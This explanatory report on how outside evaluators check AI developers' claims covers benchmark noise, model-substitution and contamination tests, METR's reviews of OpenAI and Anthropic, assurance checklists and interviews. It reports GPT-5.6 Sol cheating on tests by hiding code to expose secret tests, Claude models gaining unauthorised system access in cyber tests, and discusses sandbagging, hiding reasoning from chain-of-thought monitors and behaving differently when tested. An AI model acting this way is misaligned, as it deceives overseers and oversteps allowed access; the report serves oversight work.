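The formula assumes independent answers, meaning one answer to each of 1,100 different questions. Six runs of GPQA Diamond produce 1,188 answers, but they are worth less than that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why by separating two kinds of noise. Question noise arises because a benchmark's questions may happen to be easy or hard for a model. Answer noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. With n questions and K answers to each,

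variance of the score = (question noise + answer noise / K) / n

so repeated runs reduce only the answer noise.

Suppose each kind accounts for half the variance in the GPQA example. Six runs would then cut the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.9, and no number of further runs would bring it below 1.8. Using 1,188 different questions instead would cut it to 1.0.

If the claim is only that the model scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, the noise from the choice of questions cancels out, as it largely did in Epoch AI's comparison with developers' scores. With the same split of the noise, the developer and the evaluator could detect a gap of about 2.9 points if each averaged six runs. Repeated runs are therefore a good way to check whether a developer reported its score accurately, but they don't help much in measuring how good the model is at science.

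Evaluators can detect smaller differences between two models by giving both the same questions and comparing the results question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. An evaluator who compares only the totals needs a gap of 11 points for statistical significance. Comparing question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. The method requires each model's result on every question, so the evaluator usually has to run both models.

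Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. He uses 1/9 for the question noise in the difference between the models, but this appears to be wrong, because his assumptions imply 1/12. With that correction, the gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so the extra answers still help by a similar amount.

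The standard error needs a further correction when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate. He also warns against turning down a model's randomness setting to get steadier scores. This changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation in its answers, which repeated runs would average out, into variation between questions, which would remain.

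Published rankings often don't account for statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating it, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

| Developer's test, re-run | Private test, compared with models that had similar public scores | Likely explanations | Next step |
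|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | Keeps its place | The claim holds for this skill | Accept it |
| Same score | Falls well behind | The developer chose a favourable test, questions leaked, or the tests measure different skills | Rely on the private result and check for leaks |
| Lower score | Keeps its place | The settings or harness differ | Ask the developer for the exact settings |
| Lower score | Falls well behind | A weaker model is answering, or the developer overstated the score | Check which model answered |
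| Higher score | Either | The model has changed, or it found answers during the test | Read the transcripts |

Before contacting a developer about a lower score, an evaluator should also check whether it scores other developers' models lower than they report. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and limits on computing. If an evaluator's scores are about 5 points low for every developer, a 5-point shortfall for one of them is no evidence against that developer's claim.

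Outside tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026, confirmed its developer's account of its general standing but not the size of its lead over Claude Opus 4.8. The developer reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and beat every other model in the comparison. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, the testing company Artificial Analysis then gave K3 57 on its overall index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On its private test of long office tasks, only Fable 5 scored higher than K3. But the developer had also shown K3 well ahead of Opus 4.8 on nearly every benchmark, while Artificial Analysis put the two about level.

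### Checking which model answered

A re-run tests whatever model answers the requests, which may not be the one the developer described. A company that resells access can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family and a fine-tuned variant. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed an identity check. One service that claimed to offer GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

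Statistical tests can detect many model substitutions from text alone. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies on models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, each model picks some numbers more often than others. The evaluator asks a trusted copy of the model five such questions, 1,000 times each, and records how often each answer appears. The evaluator then asks the suspect service each question 50 times and compares the results.

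Suppose the trusted copy picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the suspect service picks it in 15 of 50. If both were the same model, its estimated rate of picking 7 would be 615 / 1,050, or 59%, and the suspect should have picked it about 29 times. By a chi-squared test, the standard test for such counts, the chance of the same model producing a difference this large is less than 1 in 10,000. The method runs this test on each of five questions and combines the results so that one very unlikely result can dominate. A substitute that matches the real model on four questions can still fail because of the fifth.

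Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, which gave 240 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. A check cost at most 5 cents, and the stored reference cost less than a dollar.

A reseller that substitutes a weaker model on only some requests is harder to catch, since most of the answers are genuine. Zhang and colleagues designed a test for this, which also uses random numbers and strings. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. Those figures cover only pairs of models that the test could tell apart reasonably well. A reseller could also evade the test by recognising the odd questions and sending only those to the real model.

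If the developer has published the model's parameters, the evaluator can run a local copy and compare the service with it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and uses the local copy's probabilities to rank it against the copy's own answers, typically 100 of them according to *DiFR* (2025). If the service runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly, and a cluster at one end suggests a substitute.

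When a service fails a check, an evaluator can reasonably conclude that it behaves differently from the reference, but the failure does not prove fraud. Miao and colleagues found that small changes to the settings made some unchanged models fail, and their test cannot distinguish a different model from a hidden prompt or an added tool. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 of the pairs, which they attribute to differences in precision and low-level software. An evaluator should therefore find out why a service failed before accusing anyone.

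All these tests need a trusted reference, which for a closed model is normally the developer's own service. They can detect a reseller serving a different model, but they cannot show that the developer's service runs the model described in its system card. They would not have revealed that the o3 OpenAI released was smaller than the o3 it had announced, because almost nobody outside the company could sample the announced version. An evaluator who stores a reference on launch day can, however, detect later changes to the developer's service.

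### Checking for leaked questions

The most common outside check for leaked questions is to give a model the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites an earlier result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, was given the first 60% of each question in the MATH-500 benchmark and completed 54.6% of the questions exactly. That result is hard to explain unless the questions were in its training data.

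Anand tested how often this check raises false alarms. He gave seven models 60 recent problems from the AIME mathematics competition, half of them published after all seven models were released. The models never completed a problem exactly when they saw 40% or 60% of it, but they did so in 8.6% of cases when they saw 80%. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess.

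An evaluator can avoid most false alarms by showing at most 60% of a question, ignoring questions with fewer than 15 words left to complete, and counting only exact matches. Giving the same questions to models from other families also helps, since a phrase that they all complete is merely predictable. Anand applied this comparison to MATH-500, using a looser measure of word overlap. The comparison left 11.4% of the questions under suspicion for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at most 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

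The check can also miss leaks. DeepSeek built one of the seven models by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet the resulting model completed only 2.6% of the MATH-500 questions exactly. It may have kept the benefit of the leaked questions while losing the ability to recite them, although Anand says his data don't prove this.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that developers could hide a leak of benchmark questions into training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on half the questions in six benchmarks, which raised its average score by 8.8 points, and then applied ten detection methods. Given one question the model had seen and one it had not, the best method identified the seen one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After a short period of reinforcement learning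 (training by trial and reward) on other questions, every method did worse, but the model still scored 5 points higher than one that had never seen the questions. When the leaked questions came in the last stage of training, with worked reasoning, most methods did about as well as guessing.

Many of these methods also need the probability a model gives each word, which a public interface may not show. A clean result should therefore hardly change an evaluator's mind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and access used, not as evidence of clean training data.

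Testing a model on new questions works better than trying to detect contamination, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) describe five ways for answers to reach a model and argue that keeping the questions private stops only the first.

| Type | What reaches the model | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself | Use unpublished questions |
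| Derivative | The document behind the question | Write questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event it is supposed to predict | Ask about events that were unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Block web access and read the transcripts |

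For the distributional type, the evaluator should choose the changes before seeing any scores and ignore any drop small enough to be due to chance. The acquired type depends on the individual run, so the benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance. If the evaluator leaves web search on, the model may find the same answers online and reproduce the developer's score.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

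When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, one problem was that the model found answers during a test. METR had more than ordinary access. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier work on risk.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some tasks it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in one it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

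| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The standard method assumes that Sol could not have done any of those tasks honestly, while counting cheating as success assumes that it could have done all of them. Its honest ability probably lies between the two resulting estimates, but that range is too wide to be useful. Discarding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

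METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an evaluator who treats it and OpenAI's scores as separate evidence would be counting some of the same scores twice. The trend is independent of OpenAI but would be a poor guide if Sol had made a sudden jump.

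OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve METR's text. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. METR could publish anything that relied only on information that is now public, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

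Readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved an alarming conclusion. It did approve a detailed account of cheating, which is some evidence that it didn't use the review to suppress bad news. Even so, METR's findings about cheating deserve more weight than its reassurance about risk, because the findings are unflattering to OpenAI and outsiders can look for the same behaviour in the released model.

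METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. That argument is weaker because Sol misbehaved fairly openly. The detections show that OpenAI can catch open misbehaviour, but they give much less reason to think it would catch a model that hides its misbehaviour.

### What outside tests cannot settle

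Outside tests are too small to rule out rare behaviour. An evaluator needs about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million. At 10 cents each, those conversations would cost $300,000 before grading. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce the same behaviour about 100 times a day. The developer's own logs are therefore a much better place to look, but only if the developer's monitoring can recognise the behaviour.

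Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model at all, and a released model from the same company is a poor substitute.

Training history is nearly as hard to check from outside, because different histories can produce the same answers. An evaluator can use new questions to test whether a skill is real, but not to find out what the developer put in the training data or whether it did so deliberately. Finding that out requires training records or a written assurance from the developer.

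An outsider also can't be sure that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment because it could read the model's raw chain of thought, which most outsiders can't. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. An evaluator can disguise a test as ordinary work and compare the results with those of an obvious test. A large difference is good evidence that the model treats tests differently. If there is no difference, the model may behave consistently, or it may have recognised the disguised test too.

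Improvement in a model's observed behaviour can be hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It considers this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

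## Questioning the developer: documents, written assurances and interviews

A model's written reasoning may look innocent because the model has nothing to hide, or because training taught it to leave out anything incriminating. The text can look the same in both cases, so evaluators may not be able to tell them apart with outside tests. They therefore have to ask the developer, which can check its training records.

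The questioning has five steps:

1. Find the facts on which the developer's conclusion depends.
2. Ask the developer to confirm each one in writing.
3. Ask how it knows.
4. Compare the answers with documents and data.
5. Interview staff who have not seen the official answers.

METR did most of this in 2025, when Anthropic asked it to review a trial version of a risk report. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the questions METR asked and some of the answers.

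### Finding the facts that matter

To find the important facts, an evaluator can suppose that each one is false and check whether the conclusion still holds. One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That claim depends heavily on how Anthropic trained the model, because a model that has learned to keep its motives out of its chain of thought would look harmless to anyone reading its reasoning. Anthropic also cited the model's weakness to simple jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability. METR thought this was barely evidence, so an evaluator short of time need not ask about it.

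Developers seldom identify which evidence their conclusions depend on. METR complained that Anthropic had not specified which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they proved wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. The evaluator therefore often has to list the claims before anyone can check them, and may leave out a fact that only the developer knows is important.

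### METR's assurance checklist

A written assurance is a developer's signed or recorded answer to a specific factual question on which an evaluator's conclusion depends. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked it to state whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. It had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Four of the assumptions, in shortened form, were:

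| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The model had no training that would silently reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy or AI research | A low test score may reflect a suppressed ability that someone could restore |
| Training did not directly penalise the chain of thought for containing reasoning about deception, scheming or cheating | Clean reasoning text is weak evidence of good motives |
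| Nobody saw the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have caught it | Test scores may understate what the model can do |
| METR's access and information were good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally | METR's own tests may set the limit too low |

The third assumption is well worded because it covers the search as well as the result. A company that never looked for deliberate underperformance could truthfully say it had seen none. Several other items cover only "known" reasons for concern, so a developer that knows little can honestly confirm them. An evaluator who uses such wording should also ask who looked and where.

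Another item asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. Such a confirmation is equivalent to the salesman's "I have reported everything I know" in Milgrom's model, and METR had no way to verify it. The item is still worth including, because a developer that has confirmed it in writing can't easily explain away an omission discovered later.

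METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers. Employees who spot a false answer can object, although how many would do so depends partly on legal protection for whistleblowers. But staff who have read the official answers can no longer give an independent account, so it would be better to hold the interviews first and circulate the answers afterwards.

Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. The public can read the questions without knowing, in most cases, whether Anthropic confirmed the assumption, so readers would be mistaken to treat the checklist as established facts about Opus 4.

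### How Anthropic's answer about the chain of thought changed

After reading the answers and other internal material, METR asked for more detail on five subjects. One was training pressure on the chain of thought, which arises when training rewards depend, directly or indirectly, on what the model writes in its reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing about cheating may learn either not to cheat or to cheat without writing about it.

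Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been. It revised parts of the risk report and later described publicly, in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, how it had dealt with such pressures in several models.

Anthropic most likely gave its first answer in good faith but did not look closely enough. METR had no independent way to refute the word "negligible", so Anthropic could have repeated it, probably without being caught. The correction weakened Anthropic's own argument, which makes it believable and counts in the company's favour. But the first answer was also in writing, to a question Anthropic knew mattered, and one request for detail led the company to correct it. An evaluator should give a bare "confirmed" much less weight than an answer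 that describes how the developer checked.

The wording of a question also affects whether staff consult records before answering. A busy member of staff can answer "Was the pressure negligible?" with a judgement from memory. To answer "Which stages of training used a reward that could depend on the reasoning text, and how much of the training did they cover?", they would have to look it up.

The correction strengthened one of METR's main objections. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding a deceptive motive, partly because it would have had to devise its strategy without any written reasoning. METR replied that hiding a motive might come naturally to the model, or that the model might have learned to do it in training, and that Anthropic's private answers made this more plausible. METR still agreed that the risk was low, citing the model's limited abilities and experience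 with earlier models. The same correction would therefore do more damage to a safety argument about a stronger model.

Evaluators should also check that an answer covers everything they asked. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, such as the system card. According to METR's summary, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of failures to follow its safety policy relating to sabotage. An employee's complaint about an ordinary error in the system card might not count as such a report. There is no sign that anyone had made such a complaint, but a follow-up question would have settled it.

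### Comparing the answers with documents

Documents that existed before the evaluator asked for them are usually better evidence than ones written in reply, because nobody wrote them for the evaluator. For the pilot review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, the evidence it had used internally to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, and a draft review by an internal team whose job was to criticise the report. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4, so METR had one source outside the company.

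Evaluators cannot always check a developer's answer against a document. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not be dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, citing an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the estimate and received the method in stages, but could not directly verify the figures. Anthropic also redacted the estimates from the public report, so readers have to trust both Anthropic's figures and METR's reading of them. METR thought the redaction appropriate, but said that these details about how the models differed were the only redactions material to its assessment.

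#### The survey of 16 employees

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of the company's automated tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on the survey. What readers could learn about the result depended on which document they had:

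| Source | Account of the result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report | None of the 16 believed the model could reach this level |
| System card for Opus 4.6 | At first, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible; Anthropic followed up and concluded that they had meant a different threshold or had changed their minds |
| Anthropic's letters to METR | One of those five never directly answered the question |

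METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) compared the first two accounts and found that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result. The missing answer appears in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had counted it as a "no" and told METR that the employee "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it is Anthropic's interpretation, and readers could not see that the count depended on it. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

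The follow-up was a bigger problem than the miscount. Anthropic went back only to the five employees whose answers implied higher risk, so the follow-up could correct only answers that overstated the risk. If any of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody found out. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

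METR also asked for the survey questions. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the most important question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. A reader of the published results could not have known this. Whenever a developer relies on a survey, the evaluator should ask for the full wording and each respondent's first answers.

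METR published two versions of the May review, an original that covers what Anthropic first wrote and an update that assumes Anthropic would fix the miscount. METR (2026) recommends the original, which is the better guide to how careful a developer is. A risk report that looks sound after an outside review owes some of its quality to the reviewers. A draft of METR's pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

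#### Private answers to METR's questions

For the March review, METR asked Anthropic to clarify or expand on more than two dozen points. Because of the replies, METR withdrew three objections and downgraded a fourth, which concerned an automated scan of Anthropic's training tasks for incentives to seek power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic added that staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing that looked more worrying than in the rest.

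Another reply revealed flaws in the method of Anthropic's experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably less capable of this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes seem right. Although the correction favoured Anthropic by making the model look less dangerous, the original error is still evidence of how carefully the company ran its tests.

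When a private answer resolves an objection, readers learn that METR is satisfied without learning why. The evaluator should ask the developer to put the answer in the published report. Anthropic did this for one of the three withdrawn objections. METR had objected that the report left out Opus 4.6's score on a test of its ability to misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, and Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low. Anthropic then added information to the revised report, and METR removed the objection from its updated review.

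#### Asking for the records themselves

A request for records can lead a developer to discover an error before the evaluator reads them. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

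Collecting the files for METR made Anthropic's staff go through them again, whether or not METR suspected anything. An evaluator should therefore ask for all the records behind an important claim, even if it will have time to read only a few, and ask the developer how it knows the set is complete.

### Interviewing staff

After METR had seen Anthropic's checklist answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and allowed METR to contact these volunteers and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the official answers.

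One interview is a very weak test. Suppose that an official answer is false, and that one in five of the relevant staff know this and would say so. If the evaluator picks people at random, the chance that at least one of n interviews exposes the false answer is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 20% for one interview, 89% for ten and just over 95% for fourteen. If only one person in fifty knows, even fourteen interviews would expose it only about a quarter of the time. In that case it is much better to work out who would know and ask for them by name.

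Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random sample. Employees who are comfortable with the company's position may be more willing to talk to an outsider, or those with a grievance may be, and the evaluator can't tell which. Permission to contact other employees was therefore more valuable than the open call. Evaluators can find names by looking up the people who wrote internal documents, or by asking each person who else worked on the matter.

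Interview questions should concern things the employee did or saw. Someone who worked on a training run can say whether its rewards depended on the reasoning text, but may have no better idea than the evaluator whether the effect was negligible. People can misjudge effects even on their own work. In METR's trial, programmers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time. The evaluator should also ask every interviewee the same factual questions, because disagreement between employees is often the first sign that an official answer is too simple.

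METR later did many more interviews. In 2026 it spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its own description, which Zvi quotes. The interviews covered a wide range of topics, but Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive ones. Fifteen interviews would probably expose a false statement that a fifth of the staff could contradict, but only if METR was allowed to raise the subject.

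METR also reported that its understanding of what might hold back Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. It might have reached a different view if it had stopped after the first few conversations, and it is still not confident in its current one. Evaluators should plan to go back to the same people with new questions. This may become easier at Anthropic, where six METR employees now have office space and access broadly like that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

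### Spot checks

After dealing with the most important facts, the evaluator may still have dozens of lesser claims and too little time to check them all. Checking a random sample is a reasonable compromise, but finding no errors in the sample is weaker evidence that the other claims are true than most people expect.

Suppose a risk report makes 40 factual claims. The evaluator draws 10 at random, compares each with the developer's records and finds that all 10 hold. If F of the 40 claims were false, the chance of drawing 10 true ones would be

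C(40 − F, 10) / C(40, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine false claims the chance is 5.2%, and with ten it is 3.5%. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out ten or more false claims, but up to nine of the 40 may still be false.

| Claims checked out of 40, all true | Most false claims that may remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 |
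| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 |

Nine is an upper limit, and for a developer with a good record the most likely number is probably much lower, so the evaluator should combine the sample with whatever else it knows. If one of the ten claims turns out to be false, the limit rises to 14, and it makes sense to check more claims.

The number of claims the evaluator checks matters much more than their share of the total. If ten claims drawn from 4,000 all proved true, up to about 26% of the 4,000 would remain in doubt, compared with 22.5% if the total were 40.

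Spot checks can reveal widespread carelessness but are unlikely to find a single error. If one of the 40 claims is false, a sample of ten misses it three times out of four, and the evaluator would have to check 38 claims to have a 95% chance of catching it. Anthropic's answer about the chain of thought was one among many, so a random draw would probably have missed the problem. METR found it by asking about it directly, because it knew the answer mattered.

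The evaluator must choose the sample. If the developer knows which claims are false and picks the ten to be checked, all ten could be true even if the other 30 are false. Even an honest developer will tend to offer its best-documented claims, which are also the most likely to be right. The evaluator should draw the sample after the developer has submitted its final answers, because a developer that knows which ten claims will be checked can take extra care over them. Wijk and colleagues drew their own sample of messages in the Hugging Face investigation.

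Sometimes a developer will say that the evidence for a claim in the sample is too sensitive to show. The evaluator should record that claim as unchecked and not replace it with another. Otherwise the developer can keep claims it doesn't want checked out of the sample by refusing to show the evidence for them.

An evaluator may prefer to pick the claims that look most doubtful. This will usually find more errors, but the formula no longer applies, and finding three false claims out of ten would not mean that 30% of the report is wrong. It is sensible to do both and report the results separately. Either way, the check only compares a claim with the developer's own records, so it won't catch an error that is also in the records.

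### Accepting a conclusion on other evidence

In the May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but rejected much of the argument for it. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate, mostly because of the survey. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

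METR also thought the argument had a gap, because AI that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed up research enormously without fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this work, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private answers also helped, but METR did not consider them sufficient.

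That reasoning is sound, but Anthropic could not have used months of public experience when it decided to release the model in February, and no such experience exists for a model that stays inside the company. An evaluator who agrees with a developer because of outside evidence should say that this is the reason, since the agreement does not make the developer's own evidence more credible and may not carry over to the next model.

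METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the amount of questioning behind them varied widely:

| Date and subject of METR's review | Evidence beyond the public report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Internal documents, checklist, written follow-ups, one interview to test the answers | Agreed that risk was low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, replies on more than two dozen points | Agreed that risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak |
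| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, private answers | Agreed that risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Agreed that risk was low, but questioned the method |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed that risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed |

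In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Such a review analyses the developer's evidence without checking it against anything else, so the reviewers' agreement should add little to an evaluator's trust in the facts Anthropic reports.

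METR may have agreed with Anthropic five times in a row because the risk from these models was low. The agreement may look suspicious, especially as Anthropic had the right to veto at least three of the reviews, but METR criticised the reasoning or the evidence every time. In November it also disputed a conclusion that mattered to Anthropic, about whether its models had reached the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where two years of progress take one. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed it.

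The evidence seems to justify the cautious word "plausible". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish did not contest the finding. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

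An evaluator should question a developer about its thresholds separately from its overall estimate of risk. Anthropic, for example, planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reached one of its thresholds. A developer can correctly judge that the present danger is low and still notice too late that its own policy calls for more safeguards.

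## Proving a result without handing over the model

When an evaluator questions a developer, the answers and most of the supporting documents still come from the developer. For a test score, there is sometimes a better option, because a score is the output of a computation and several techniques can produce evidence of what a computer ran.

The developer doesn't want anyone to copy the model's parameters (often called weights), the numbers set by training, while the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, because they could end up in training data. At present, the evaluator usually accepts the risk of exposing its questions, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private games. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports no known case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's parameters to keep a test secret.

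### Publishing a fingerprint in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the file. A developer that publishes the fingerprint therefore commits itself to a file it hasn't yet shown anyone.

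Suppose a developer writes this plan before it tests a model:

> GPQA Diamond, all 198 questions, 6 runs at high effort, report the average. Random code: k7Qm2xVw94…

The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its test plan combined with a random code, runs the test, and then releases the plan, the code and the score. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. If the developer had changed "average" to "best" in the plan after publishing the fingerprint, the two would not match. Without the random code, a rival could compute the fingerprints of a few thousand likely plans and find out which one the developer had chosen before the plan was released.

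To cheat, the developer would need two plans with the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 11 billion years at 10²¹ attempts a second, unless someone discovers a flaw in the function.

A much easier way for a developer to cheat is to publish fingerprints of 20 plans and later release only the plan that turned out well. The evaluator should therefore insist on a numbered public list of commitments and ask the developer to release every plan on it. A developer could also run the test first and write the plan afterwards. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing new questions at random after the developer has published fingerprints of both the plan and the model.

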